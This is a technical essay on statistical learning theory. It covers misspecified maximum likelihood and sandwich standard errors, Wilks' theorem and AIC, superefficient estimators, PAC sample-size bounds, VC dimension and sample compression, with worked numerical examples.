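Few models are exactly right. Cosma Shalizi, reviewing a monograph on misspecification by the econometrician Halbert White, thinks it would be stupid to assume that correct specification is at all common. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, worked out what maximum likelihood does when the model is misspecified.

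Most of the derivation survives. If no θ gives the true distribution P, let θ* be the value that minimises the risk R within the family. It is the member of the family closest to P in KL divergence. The gradient of R is still zero at θ*, so the expansion and both limit theorems go through with θ* in place of θ₀. The proof that G = H does not, because it averages the derivatives of f under f itself, and the data no longer come from f. The limit stays in its longer form:

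√n(θ̂ − θ*) → N(0, H⁻¹GH⁻¹)

Statisticians call this covariance the sandwich because G sits between two copies of H⁻¹. To estimate it, the analyst replaces H with the sample average of the loss's second derivatives, and G with the sample average of each gradient's outer product with itself, all evaluated at θ̂.

Suppose the help desk's calls come in bursts, so that the hourly count has mean 4 and variance 12. The best Poisson model still has θ* = 4, but H = 1/4 and G = 12/16, so the sandwich variance is 4 × 0.75 × 4 = 12, the true variance of a count. With n = 400 hours, the Poisson formula gives a standard error of √(4/400) = 0.10, while the correct one is √(12/400) = 0.17. An interval of ±1.96 Poisson standard errors covers the true mean about 74% of the time, and more data does not improve this coverage, because both standard errors shrink at the same rate. White showed that the standard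 likelihood-based tests are invalid under misspecification and gave versions that remain valid. He also turned the equality G = H into a test of the model, in which a large difference between the two estimated matrices, as here, is evidence that the model is wrong.

The sandwich corrects the standard error of θ̂ but does not correct the model. Suppose the bursty counts follow a negative binomial distribution, a common model for counts with extra variance. The true probability of an hour without calls is then 11%. Under the best Poisson model, it is e⁻⁴ = 1.8%, however many hours the help desk records. The estimate of the mean was right only because a Poisson fit recovers the mean even when the counts are not Poisson. White's general result is that the estimate converges to a well-defined limit, which may not be the quantity the analyst wants. The sandwich estimate is also noisier than the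 simple formula, so it can do worse when the sample is small and the model is correct.

### From parameter error to prediction error

The same expansion converts an error in θ into excess risk. The gradient of R is zero at θ*, so the first term that matters is quadratic:

R(θ̂) − R(θ*) ≈ ½ (θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ̂ − θ*)

In directions where the risk is nearly flat, a parameter error adds little excess risk. The data also determine θ poorly in those directions, and for a correct model the two effects cancel exactly. The vector √n H^(1/2)(θ̂ − θ₀) then converges in distribution to d independent standard normal variables. Therefore 2n times the excess risk converges in distribution to the sum of their squares, which has a chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom. Ostrovskii and Bach call this Wilks' theorem. In 1938 Samuel Wilks proved the version for the empirical risk, in which 2n[Rₙ(θ₀)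 − Rₙ(θ̂)] has the same limit.

The chi-square distribution has mean d, so the average excess log loss is about d/(2n). This formula does not depend on the true parameters or the distribution of the inputs. A logistic regression and a Poisson regression with ten weights each have the same limit.

With d = 10 and n = 1,000, the average excess log loss is 0.005, so the geometric mean of the probabilities the fitted model gives to the observed outcomes is about 0.5% lower than for the best model in the family. The 95th percentile of the chi-square law with 10 degrees of freedom is 18.3, so the excess should be below 18.3/2,000 = 0.009 in 95% of samples. Ostrovskii and Bach also give an upper bound on the high percentiles, (√d + √(2 log(1/δ)))²/(2n), which shows how the excess depends on the failure probability δ. At δ = 0.05 the bound is 0.016, compared with the exact figure of 0.009.

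The value d/(2n) is the mean of the limiting distribution, and the actual mean at finite n can be very different. If the help desk received no calls in any sampled hour, the Poisson estimate would be θ̂ = 0, and its log loss on the first later call would be infinite. With θ₀ = 4 and n = 400, this has probability e^(−1,600), which is negligible in practice, but any positive probability of infinite loss makes the expected excess risk infinite at every n. The percentiles do not have this problem, so they are safer to report.

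Under misspecification, the average excess becomes d_eff/(2n), where the effective dimension d_eff is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of H⁻¹G. For the bursty help desk, d_eff = 4 × 0.75 = 3, so one parameter adds as much average excess as three would in a correct model. For linear regression, Ostrovskii and Bach show that d_eff = d whatever the shape of the noise distribution, provided the noise is independent of the inputs and has the assumed variance.

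The effective dimension d_eff can exceed d when the noise depends on the inputs. In the dragging-force example, let the weight X be uniform between 0 and 3.46, so that X² still averages 4, and let the noise variance be X²/4, which still averages 1. Heavier objects then give noisier measurements. In this case H = 4, G = E[X⁴]/4 = 7.2 and d_eff = 1.8, so the usual standard error of the slope is too small by a factor of √1.8 = 1.34. The effective dimension can also be smaller than d, for instance when the noise has a smaller variance than the model assumes.

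### Akaike's correction

The training loss Rₙ(θ̂) underestimates the expected loss R(θ̂) on average, because the learner chose θ̂ to minimise Rₙ. Expanding R around its minimum θ* gives R(θ̂) ≈ R(θ*) + Q, where Q = ½ (θ̂ − θ*)ᵀH(θ̂ − θ*). Expanding Rₙ around its own minimum θ̂ gives Rₙ(θ*) ≈ Rₙ(θ̂) + Q, with the same Q up to smaller terms. Since Rₙ(θ*) equals R(θ*) on average, the average generalisation gap is about 2E[Q], which is d/n for a correct model. Half of the gap arises because θ̂ fits noise in the sample, and the other half because θ̂ has a higher expected loss than θ*. Lin's *Asymptotic Theory and AIC* derives the gap for a wrong model, where the trace of H⁻¹G replaces d.

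In the 1970s, the statistician Hirotugu Akaike turned this calculation into a rule for choosing between models. Akaike's information criterion (AIC) is 2nRₙ(θ̂) + 2d, and the analyst picks the model with the smallest value. Dividing by 2n gives the training loss plus d/n. Suppose n = 1,000, and a model with 10 weights has a training log loss of 0.400 while one with 30 weights has 0.385. The corrected figures are 0.410 and 0.415, so the smaller model has the lower AIC.

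AIC does not certify the risk of either model, because its correction is right on average over samples and a single sample can be far from the average. If the loss on one example has standard deviation 0.5, then Rₙ(θ*) has standard deviation 0.016 at n = 1,000, more than the correction of 0.010. Comparisons between models are less affected, because both training losses come from the same sample and much of the noise cancels.

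By Wilks' theorem, when one model adds a single useless parameter to the other, AIC keeps it with the probability that a chi-square variable with one degree of freedom exceeds 2. This probability is 16% and does not fall as n grows. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) uses a penalty of log n per parameter instead of 2, so its probability of keeping a useless parameter tends to zero. However, BIC has a drawback that the usual limit theorems do not show.

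### Can another estimator do better?

The Cramér–Rao inequality gives a limit on accuracy at every n. Let T be an unbiased estimator of a single parameter θ, so that its mean is θ whatever θ is. Differentiating this identity shows that T has covariance 1 with the derivative of the total log-likelihood, which has variance nI(θ). A squared covariance is at most the product of the two variances, so

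Var(T) ≥ 1/(nI(θ))

The help desk's sample mean has variance θ/n, which exactly equals the bound, but this is unusual. For the square of the Poisson mean, the University of Washington notes show that the best unbiased estimator has variance 4θ³/n + 2θ²/n², above the bound of 4θ³/n. The inequality also applies only to unbiased estimators, and the MLE is often biased at finite n.

Even in the limit, a biased estimator can beat the bound, as Joseph Hodges showed in 1951. Suppose n observations come from a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and variance 1. Hodges' estimator equals the sample mean X̄ if |X̄| is larger than n^(−1/4), and 0 otherwise. The standard error of X̄ is n^(−1/2), so the cutoff is n^(1/4) standard errors from zero. If θ = 0, the probability that X̄ falls inside the cutoff approaches 1 as n grows, and the estimate is then exactly right. If θ has any other fixed value,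 the cutoff eventually drops well below |θ| and the estimator almost always equals X̄, which is the MLE. In the limit, Hodges' estimator therefore matches the MLE at every nonzero θ, while at θ = 0 its variance multiplied by n tends to 0, compared with 1 for the MLE.

At any finite n, the estimator can return 0 for nonzero values of θ near the cutoff. The University of Chicago lecture notes consider the case θ = h/n^(1/4) with h between 0 and 1. With probability tending to one, the estimate is 0 and the error scaled by √n is −h n^(1/4), whose magnitude grows without limit. DasGupta and Johnstone (2014), in *Asymptotic Risk and Bayes Risk of Thresholding and Superefficient Estimates*, computed the largest mean squared error over all θ.

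| n | Cutoff | Mean squared error of X̄, at every θ | Largest mean squared error of Hodges' estimator | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.316 | 0.01 | 0.0558 | 5.6 |
| 2,500 | 0.141 | 0.0004 | 0.0126 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.032 | 0.000001 | 0.0008 | about 800 |

The comparison with X̄ gets worse as n grows. The pointwise limit does not show this because the values of θ where the estimator does badly move towards zero, so any fixed θ is bad only up to some sample size. DasGupta and Johnstone prove that the two risks cross when θ is roughly one standard error from zero, and the estimator beats X̄ only when θ is closer to zero than that.

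Two theorems make precise the sense in which maximum likelihood is asymptotically optimal. Jaroslav Hájek's convolution theorem of 1970 covers regular estimators, whose limiting distribution stays the same when the true value is θ₀ + t/√n instead of θ₀, for any fixed t. The limiting distribution of any regular estimator is that of the MLE, N(0, I(θ₀)⁻¹), plus independent noise. Hodges' estimator is not regular at zero, so the theorem does not cover it there. The local asymptotic minimax theorem does not require regularity and instead bounds the worst-case loss near θ₀. For any estimator, it considers the largest expected loss over all θ within δ/√n of θ₀, with errors scaled by √n. As n and then δ go to infinity, the limit of this quantity is at least the expected loss under N(0, I(θ₀)⁻¹). The theorem holds for any loss that is symmetric and has convex level sets, such as squared error.

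These theorems still allow an estimator to do better at particular parameter values. *A constrained risk inequality for general losses* (2018) proves lower bounds showing that an estimator like Hodges', which does unusually well at one point, must have inflated error elsewhere. It also notes that the trade-off is less clear-cut in three or more dimensions. Charles Stein discovered that in those dimensions an estimator can have a smaller mean squared error than the sample mean of a normal distribution at every θ. Its advantage fades as θ moves away from the point towards which it shrinks, so the worst-case error does not change.

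Hodges' trick is common in modern practice. Some penalised regression methods set small coefficients to exactly zero, and their designers advertised an "oracle property": in the limit, the method does as well as if the analyst had known which coefficients were zero. Leeb and Pötscher (2007), in *Sparse Estimators and the Oracle Property, or the Return of Hodges' Estimator*, showed that every estimator which finds the zeros with probability tending to one has a worst-case scaled squared error that grows without limit as the sample size increases. When all coefficients are zero, such an estimator returns exactly zero with probability tending to one. When the coefficients are s/√n for a fixed list of numbers s, the samples are so similar to those from the all-zero case that any event with vanishing probability in one case has vanishing probability in the other. So the estimator also returns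 zero in the second case with probability tending to one, and its scaled error is then the length of s. Since s can be arbitrarily long, the worst-case error has no upper limit.

The theorem covers maximum likelihood after model selection by BIC because BIC is consistent. Leeb and Pötscher also simulated the smoothly clipped absolute deviation (SCAD) estimator, a penalised method with the oracle property. The original tests of SCAD used a single set of eight coefficients, three large and five exactly zero, which happens to favour the method. When Leeb and Pötscher moved the true coefficients slightly away from those values, SCAD could perform rather poorly. When they tuned it to find zeros, its worst-case performance relative to maximum likelihood got worse as the sample grew.

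### Planning a study and reporting its result

Before collecting data, an analyst can use the limiting variance to choose n. If the help desk wants to know its mean to within ±0.1 with 95% confidence, it needs 1.96√(θ/n) = 0.1, or n = 384θ. This requires a guess at θ, the quantity the study is meant to estimate. A guess of θ = 4 gives 1,537 hours, but if the variance turns out to be 12, the study needed 4,610. The d/(2n) law requires no such guess when the model is correct. For example, a model with ten weights needs about 5,000 examples to reach an average excess log loss of 0.001. If the model is wrong, the analyst has to guess d_eff instead.

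The analyst can replace the unknown values with estimates from the data. Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture 12* does this by either evaluating the Fisher information at θ̂ or using the observed information, which is the average second derivative of the loss on the sample. Both methods are valid in the limit by Slutsky's theorem. Standard software reports the resulting standard errors for logistic regression, usually applying the sandwich only if the user asks for it. The same estimates give d_eff, and so an estimate of the excess risk.

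Limit theorems like these do not give the sample size at which they become accurate. At n = 1,000, the error in the d/(2n) formula could exceed the 0.005 it predicts. Finding an explicit sample size requires further assumptions, for example about how quickly the curvature of the loss changes as θ moves. Geyer recommends a simulation check, the parametric bootstrap, which draws many artificial samples from the fitted model, refits the model to each one, and checks whether the intervals cover the parameter value that generated the samples. This tests the normal approximation at the actual n, but only under the assumption that the model is correct. In the help desk example, the artificial counts would have variance 4 instead of 12, and the interval that actually covers 74% of the time would appear to cover 95%.

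## PAC theory: sample sizes that hold for every distribution

A PAC theorem gives an explicit sample size for a chosen accuracy ε and failure probability δ, which a limit theorem does not. The theory is most complete for classifiers with labels 0 and 1 under 0–1 loss, where the risk is the error rate.

### Realizable and agnostic learning

Sutherland (2025), in *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch*, gives two versions of the PAC guarantee. A learner agnostically PAC learns a class F if, for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, there is a sample size N(ε, δ) such that, for every distribution P, a learner given at least N(ε, δ) examples has excess risk within F of at most ε with probability above 1 − δ. It PAC learns F in the realizable sense if this holds for every P under which some classifier in F has zero risk. In that case, the excess risk equals the risk. Valiant's original definition was the realizable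 one and also required the learner to run in polynomial time. The sample sizes below ignore computing time.

### Counting classifiers

Suppose a class contains M classifiers and one of them is perfect. ERM returns a classifier that makes no errors on the sample, though perhaps not the perfect one. Call a classifier bad if its risk exceeds ε. A given bad classifier gets all n examples right with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). ERM can return a bad classifier only if at least one of them gets through the whole sample. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so

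Pr( ERM returns a bad classifier ) ≤ M e^(−εn)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives n = (ln M + ln(1/δ))/ε. For M = 2²⁰ (about a million classifiers), ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is (13.86 + 3.00)/0.01, or 1,686 examples.

The bound depends on the class size only through its logarithm, so doubling the number of classifiers adds 69 examples. It does not depend on the form of the classifiers, so any family whose members each fit in 20 bits needs at most 1,686 examples. A linear classifier with ten weights, each stored as a 32-bit number, needs at most about 22,500.

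Without a perfect classifier, a single mistake no longer rules a classifier out, and ERM has to compare error rates. Suppose that every empirical risk in the class is within ε/2 of the true risk, a condition known as uniform convergence. If f* is the best classifier in the class, then

R(f̂ₙ) ≤ Rₙ(f̂ₙ) + ε/2 ≤ Rₙ(f*) + ε/2 ≤ R(f*) + ε

The middle step holds because ERM chose f̂ₙ to have the lowest empirical risk. By Hoeffding's inequality, any one classifier violates the condition with probability at most 2 exp(−nε²/2). Summing this bound over all M classifiers, setting the total to δ and solving for n gives (2/ε²) ln(2M/δ), which is about 351,000 examples for the same M, ε and δ. Sutherland's version needs only 337,000 because it replaces 2M with M + 1. The first inequality needs the upper bound for all M classifiers, but the last needs the lower bound only for f*.

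The agnostic figure is 208 times the realizable one, and much of the increase is unavoidable. Suppose a learner must choose between the classifiers "always 1" and "always 0", and the label is 1 with probability 50.5%, so the wrong choice adds one percentage point of risk. ERM picks the more common label in the sample. It needs about 27,000 examples to choose correctly 95% of the time, and no learner can do better if either label might be the more common one. In the realizable case, a single mistake rules out a classifier. If one of two classifiers is perfect and the other errs on 1% of inputs, 299 examples are enough to rule out the imperfect one with probability 95%.

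### A threshold on a line

The union bound gives no guarantee for an infinite class, because M is infinite. It is also loose, because classifiers that agree almost everywhere are consistent with nearly the same samples, so adding their probabilities counts the same event many times. A direct argument can do better, as the simplest infinite class shows.

Let X be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the label be 1 when X is at least some unknown θ₀ and 0 otherwise. The learner sets its own threshold θ̂ at the smallest example labelled 1, or at 1 if there is none. It errs only on inputs between θ₀ and θ̂, so its risk is θ̂ − θ₀. The risk exceeds ε exactly when no example falls in the interval from θ₀ to θ₀ + ε. So for any ε below 1 − θ₀,

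Pr( R(θ̂) > ε ) = (1 − ε)ⁿ

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the smallest n that works is 299.

The same formula gives (1 − t/n)ⁿ as the probability that n times the risk exceeds t. This tends to e^(−t), so n times the risk converges to an exponential distribution with mean 1. The 95th percentile of that distribution is ln 20, or 3.00, which gives a sample size of 300. The two theories' sample sizes differ by only one example because the limit is the same for every P under which X has a continuous distribution. This holds because we measure the interval by its probability instead of its length. If individual inputs have positive probability, the chance of failure can only be smaller. The error shrinks like 1/n and its limit is not normal, because the 0–1 loss is not differentiable and the usual Taylor expansion does not apply.

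The two theories give different sample sizes for a different rule, which puts the threshold halfway between the largest example labelled 0 and the smallest labelled 1. Measured in probability and scaled by n, the distances from θ₀ to these two examples tend to independent exponential variables. The scaled risk tends to half their absolute difference, which is exponential with mean 1/2. This limit holds for every P whose density is continuous and positive at θ₀, and it suggests that 150 examples are enough. But if the density falls off very steeply on both sides of θ₀, the example that is farther away in probability is much farther away in distance. The midpoint is then almost as far from θ₀ in probability as that example, and the rule needs more than 360 examples. The limit still holds for this distribution, but it is accurate only at much larger n. In the worst case over all distributions,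 the midpoint rule needs more examples than the one-sided rule, although its limiting mean risk is half as large.

### VC dimension

The general theory replaces the number of classifiers with the number of ways they can label a finite set of points. A class shatters a set of points if it can label them in every possible way, and its VC dimension d is the size of the largest set it shatters. Thresholds have d = 1 because they shatter any single point but no pair, since they can never label the left point 1 and the right point 0. Intervals on a line have dimension 2, and rectangles with sides parallel to the axes have dimension 4. Linear classifiers through the origin with d weights have dimension d.

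By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class of dimension d can label n points in at most (en/d)^d ways when n is at least d. With d = 10 and n = 1,000, the bound is about 10²⁴, out of about 10³⁰¹ possible labellings.

To use this count, Vapnik and Chervonenkis imagined a second sample of n examples. A classifier with risk above ε makes at least εn/2 errors on the second sample with probability at least one half, provided n ≥ 8/ε. The chance that some bad classifier fits the first sample perfectly is therefore at most twice the chance that some classifier makes no errors on the first sample and at least εn/2 on the second. Now fix all 2n examples, pair them up, and swap the members of each pair according to a coin flip. All the errors land in the second sample with probability at most 2^(−εn/2). Only the labellings of these 2n points matter, so the union bound runs over a finite number of cases:

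Pr( some bad classifier fits the sample ) ≤ 2 × (number of labellings of 2n points) × 2^(−εn/2)

For thresholds there are 2n + 1 labellings, and the bound falls to 5% at n = 3,630. The agnostic version uses the same technique. Sutherland gives a sufficient sample size of (8/ε²) times the larger of ln(2/δ) and 4d ln(32d/ε²), which is about 4.1 million for d = 1. Any agnostic learner needs at least 27,000 examples, because the two constant classifiers are both thresholds.

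| Class and learner (ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05) | Perfect classifier in the class? | Sufficient examples |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds, smallest example labelled 1 | Yes | 299 |
| Thresholds, any rule that fits the sample | Yes | 368 |
| Thresholds, by the general VC argument | Yes | 3,630 |
| 2²⁰ classifiers, ERM | Yes | 1,686 |
| 2²⁰ classifiers, ERM | Not assumed | 351,000 |
| Any class of VC dimension 1, ERM | Not assumed | 4.1 million |

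For binary classifiers, finite VC dimension is equivalent to learnability. Sutherland states this "fundamental theorem of statistical learning", a name from the textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, as the equivalence of six conditions:

1. The class has uniform convergence.
2. Every ERM rule agnostically PAC learns it.
3. Some learner agnostically PAC learns it.
4. Every ERM rule PAC learns it in the realizable case.
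5. Some learner PAC learns it in the realizable case.
6. Its VC dimension is finite.

Condition 1 implies 2 by the three-step inequality above, and 2 implies 3, 4 and 5 almost by definition. The two-sample argument shows that 6 implies 1. Showing that 5 implies 6 requires a proof that no learner succeeds when the dimension is infinite.

Outside this setting, the equivalence no longer holds. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (Zou, 2026) studies classifiers that are undefined on some inputs, such as those close to a boundary. Classes of these classifiers are still learnable when their VC dimension is finite, with the same order of sample size, but ERM can fail on them. With infinitely many labels, a class can be learnable without uniform convergence.

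### No free lunch

If the sample size n is at most half the VC dimension, then for any learner there is a distribution, realizable by the class, on which the learner's risk exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

To prove this, take 2n points that the class shatters, let P be uniform on them, and choose their labels by fair coin flips. The class contains a perfect classifier for every labelling. The sample covers at most n of the points, so a fresh input falls outside it with probability at least 1/2. The label of such an input is independent of the sample, so the learner misclassifies it with probability 1/2. The learner's expected risk, averaged over labellings, is therefore at least 1/4, and so at least one labelling gives an expected risk of at least 1/4. Because risk lies between 0 and 1, under that labelling it exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

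If the VC dimension is infinite, this applies at every n, so no sample size works for all distributions. But the hard distribution changes with n, so the theorem does not give a single distribution on which the learner fails at every n, and a learner for such a class may still be consistent.

The same construction gives a lower bound for larger samples. P puts most of its probability on one shattered point and spreads (d − 1)/(4n) over the others, so the sample probably misses at least half of them. Sutherland's calculation gives a risk above (d − 1)/(32n) with probability above 1%. In the agnostic case, the proof gives the rare points noisy labels close to 50–50, and the excess risk exceeds √(d/(320n)) with probability at least 1/64. Kontorovich and Pinelis (2018), in *Exact Lower Bounds for the Agnostic Probably-Approximately-Correct (PAC) Machine Learning Model*, raised that probability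 to 0.238 when n is at least 12.8d. They also found the smallest worst-case average excess risk any learner can achieve, which is about 0.17√(d/n) when n is large compared with d.

People sometimes draw conclusions that no-free-lunch theorems don't support. David Wolpert showed in 1996 that, averaged over all possible labellings of unseen inputs, every learner does equally well. Sutherland quotes a website claiming that this result calls all of science into question, and replies that the world is not uniformly random. She makes a similar objection to a 2024 argument by Iris van Rooij and colleagues, who concluded from a hardness theorem that human-like AI is out of reach in the near future. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, the theorem shows that for every fast learner there is some distribution on which it does no better than guessing. It does not show whether human behaviour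 is such a distribution.

### The best possible rates

Upper and lower bounds now match up to constants. Zou gives the optimal sample size as (d + log(1/δ))/ε in the realizable case and (d + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic case. In terms of excess risk, the rates are d/n and √(d/n). With d = 10 and n = 10,000 these are 0.001 and 0.032, before constants. (For log loss, the d/(2n) law already gives the faster rate without a perfect predictor.)

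Michel Talagrand's 1994 work established that ERM achieves the agnostic rate, but in the realizable case ERM can miss the optimal rate by a logarithmic factor. For example, the class of classifiers that label exactly one of 100 points 1 has VC dimension 1. If P is uniform on 99 of the points, all with label 0, the perfect classifier labels the missing point 1. A proper learner, which must return a member of the class, has to guess which of the points it has not seen is the missing one. A wrong guess has risk 1/99, just over 1%. To guess right 95% of the time, the learner needs about 680 examples, because the sample has to contain nearly all of the 99 points. A learner that may answer "always 0" until it sees a 1 needs only 299 examples to reach risk at most 1% with probability 95%, whichever realizable distribution it faces. With more points and a smaller ε, the ratio between the two sample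 sizes grows like log(1/ε).

In 2016, Steve Hanneke found the first learner that achieves the optimal realizable rate for every class. *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (2026) proves that a much simpler learner also achieves it. This learner splits the sample into three equal blocks, trains one classifier to fit each block perfectly, and takes a majority vote. In the example with 100 points, each classifier may put its 1 in the wrong place, but the vote is wrong only where at least two of them make the same mistake.

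Most real problems lie between the two cases, with a best risk R* that is small but not zero. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, found a learner with the best possible rate for every R*. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(f̂ₙ) ≤ R* + 2·10⁸ × ( √(R*(d + ln(48/δ))/n) + (d + ln(48/δ))/n )

No learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor. If R* = 0, only the second term remains and the rate is d/n. If R* = 1%, d = 10 and n = 10,000, the rate is √(0.01 × 0.001) + 0.001 ≈ 0.004, ignoring constants and the δ term. That is much closer to the realizable figure than to the agnostic one.

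Instead of using ERM on the original class, their learner predicts a missing label from the others. Given n inputs and all but one of their labels, only two complete labellings are possible, and the algorithm decides in advance which to choose from every such pair. The proof shows how to make these decisions so that predicting each label from all the others produces at most k + 120√(dk) + 7,202d errors, where k is the number made by the best classifier in the class. The learner then averages these predictions over growing portions of the sample and uses the last third of the data to choose the cut-off between 0 and 1.

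The constant makes the bound useless as a sample-size formula. With d = 1, δ = 0.05 and a perfect classifier in the class, the bound on the risk stays above 100% until n reaches about 1.6 billion. If the best risk in the class is 10%, n must reach about 4 × 10¹⁶. The true constant is probably far smaller. For the class of all labellings of d points, Kontorovich and Pinelis found that the worst-case average excess risk of ERM also approaches 0.17√(d/n). An engineer who needs a number would use the finite-class bound or the older VC bounds, which have worse rates but much smaller constants.

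The agnostic rate of √(d/n) has two causes, random labels and a class that does not contain the right rule. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, removed the first cause by assuming that every input has one fixed label, but allowed the labelling rule to lie outside the class. The required sample size still grows like 1/ε² if two classifiers in the class can disagree on arbitrarily many inputs, because a fixed but irregular labelling looks like random labels when each input appears at most once. If any two classifiers disagree on at most K inputs, memorising labels helps, and the sample size is about K^(1/3) d^(2/3)/ε for small d and moderate δ, up to logarithmic factors.

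### Compressing the sample

For some learners, a few of the training examples are enough to determine the classifier. The smallest rectangle around all the points labelled 1 depends on at most four of them, one for each side. Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes*, use this example to introduce sample compression, which Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth proposed in 1986. A compressor keeps at most k labelled examples, perhaps with a few extra bits. From these alone, a reconstructor must produce a classifier that labels the whole original sample correctly, including the discarded examples.

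Another union bound shows that compression implies learning. If the four sample positions to keep are fixed in advance, the other n − 4 examples are independent of the rectangle, so a rectangle with risk above ε classifies them all correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^(n−4). Summing this bound over all choices of up to four positions shows that about 3,200 examples are enough for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. A direct argument, which treats each side of the rectangle like a threshold with error ε/4, lowers this to 1,751.

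Littlestone and Warmuth also asked whether, conversely, every class of finite VC dimension has a compression scheme whose size depends only on d. In 1995 Sally Floyd and Warmuth conjectured that order d examples are enough. Shay Moran and Amir Yehudayoff showed in 2016 that such a scheme always exists, with size exponential in d. In November 2026, Cai and colleagues reduced the size to order d² log² d examples plus order d log² d bits. Their compressor keeps some points whose labels it does not need, which determine a short list of classifiers from the class, and a smaller number of labelled examples, which determine weights for the list. The reconstructor then takes a weighted vote.

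The AI system Cogentic, running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon model, found the proof without hints, at a cost of about $344. Its first scheme had size of order d¹⁶ up to logarithms, and it improved this in stages to d². Cai and colleagues then simplified the proof. Chernikov (2026) notes in *Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes* that the linear conjecture remains open. His theorem gives a scheme that always reconstructs a member of the class, but its size is exponential in d.

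The new scheme compresses the data to about d² examples, which gives a sample size of about d²/ε, worse than the d/ε that other learners already achieve. It matters because it shows the converse, that data labelled by any learnable class of binary classifiers can be compressed to a number of examples polynomial in d. This fails with infinitely many labels, where some learnable classes have no compression scheme of bounded size.

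### One parameter, infinite dimension

The VC dimension of linear classifiers equals the number of weights, but other classes with few parameters can be hard to learn. A standard example has a single parameter θ and labels x as 1 when sin(θx) is positive and as 0 otherwise.

Classifiers that label x as 1 when sin(θx) is positive and 0 when it is negative can produce any labelling of the points 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, down to 1/2^d. One value of θ that works is π times a sum that starts at 1 and adds 2^i for each point 1/2^i labelled 0. For the labels 1, 0, 1 on the first three points, θ = π(1 + 4) = 5π. The angles θx are then 2.5π, 1.25π and 0.625π, whose sines are positive, negative and positive. The construction works for every d, so the class has infinite VC dimension and no learner can PAC learn it.

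The construction needs θ as large as π(2^(d+1) − 1), so limiting θ makes the VC dimension finite. Suppose 0 ≤ θ ≤ B and |x| ≤ 1. As θ increases, the label of one point changes only when θx passes a multiple of π, which happens at most B/π times. The class can therefore label n points in at most nB/π + 2 ways. Shattering d points requires 2^d labellings, so d can grow only roughly as log₂ B. The dimension is between 7 and 11 for B = 1,000, and between 17 and 22 for B = 1,000,000. In the realizable case with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the two-sample argument gives a sample size of about 5,400 for B = 1,000 and 7,500 for B = 1,000,000.

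The limiting law does not depend on B. Suppose x is uniform between 0 and 1, the true value θ₀ is greater than π, and the learner chooses the smallest θ that fits the sample. As θ moves down from θ₀, the set of inputs it mislabels grows steadily, as it does for a threshold. So n times the risk tends to the same exponential law with mean 1, even if θ has no upper limit. If we use this law to choose a sample size, 300 examples are enough.

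For B = 1,000,000, 299 examples do not reliably keep the risk at or below 1% for every distribution. The class shatters 17 points. Suppose P puts probability 0.34% on each of 16 of them and the rest on the last, and the labels are chosen by coin flips before learning starts. After 299 examples, each of the 16 rare points has a 36% chance of not having appeared, in which case the learner can only guess its label. Three wrong guesses push the risk above 1%, and this happens about 57% of the time, whatever the learner does. The risk reaches zero on this distribution once the sample contains all 17 points, so the limit theorem still holds, but it does not show that the required sample size grows with B.

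The VC dimension is infinite because the digits of a real number can hold unlimited information. If a computer stores θ in 32 bits, there are at most 2³² classifiers, and the finite-class bound gives a sample size of about 2,500. Counting parameters can also overstate a class's complexity. A threshold written as θ₁ + θ₂ has two parameters but VC dimension 1.

### What the engineer can promise in advance

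An engineer with 2²⁰ classifiers can guarantee, before collecting any data, that 351,000 independent examples will, with probability 95%, yield a classifier whose error rate is within one percentage point of the lowest in the class. The guarantee does not cover how low that lowest error rate is. Squaring the size of the class, to 2⁴⁰ classifiers, raises the sample size to about 628,000. The engineer can calculate this increase in advance, but how much the larger class reduces the lowest error rate depends on P.

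A small VC dimension does not help with this, because it measures the variety of a class and not how well the class suits a problem. Sutherland notes that the VC dimension stays the same if we take any fixed labelling of the inputs, however irregular, and flip every classifier's answer wherever that labelling is 1. Thresholds flipped according to a random labelling are therefore as easy to learn, in the PAC sense, as ordinary thresholds, but few real problems have labels that fit them. Choosing a suitable class requires knowledge of the problem.

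The much smaller figure of 1,686 examples assumes that one of the classifiers is perfect, which the engineer usually cannot check beforehand. The union bound behind that figure does not use this assumption. Whatever P is, with probability at least 95%, no classifier with risk above 1% gets all 1,686 examples right. The assumption only guarantees that some classifier will fit the sample. If the best classifier has a risk of 1%, it gets all 1,686 examples right with probability of about 4 in 100 million, so the engineer will almost certainly find that no classifier fits the sample.

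## How much data a parametric model needs before the limit applies

For linear regression with normally distributed inputs, we can calculate exactly how far the limit is from the truth at every sample size. Suppose Y = β·X plus independent normal noise of variance σ², where X has d normally distributed entries with mean zero. Asymptotic theory puts the average excess risk of least squares at σ²d/n, which is the d/(2n) law rescaled from log loss to squared error. Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, gives the exact value for any n above d + 1:

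average excess risk = σ²d/(n − d − 1)

With one input of variance 1, the error in the slope is Σ Xᵢεᵢ / Σ Xᵢ², where εᵢ is the noise in example i. Its square, averaged over the noise, is σ²/Σ Xᵢ². The sum Σ Xᵢ² averages n, but the average of a reciprocal exceeds the reciprocal of the average, and here it is 1/(n − 2). The mean squared error is therefore σ²/(n − 2) rather than the limiting σ²/n. With d inputs, a matrix replaces the sum, and the sample may contain little information about some directions, so the gap grows with d.

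| d | n | Limit with d fixed, d/n | Exact value, normal inputs | Lower bound for any inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0101 | 0.0101 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.50 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 110 | 0.91 | 11.1 | 9.1 |

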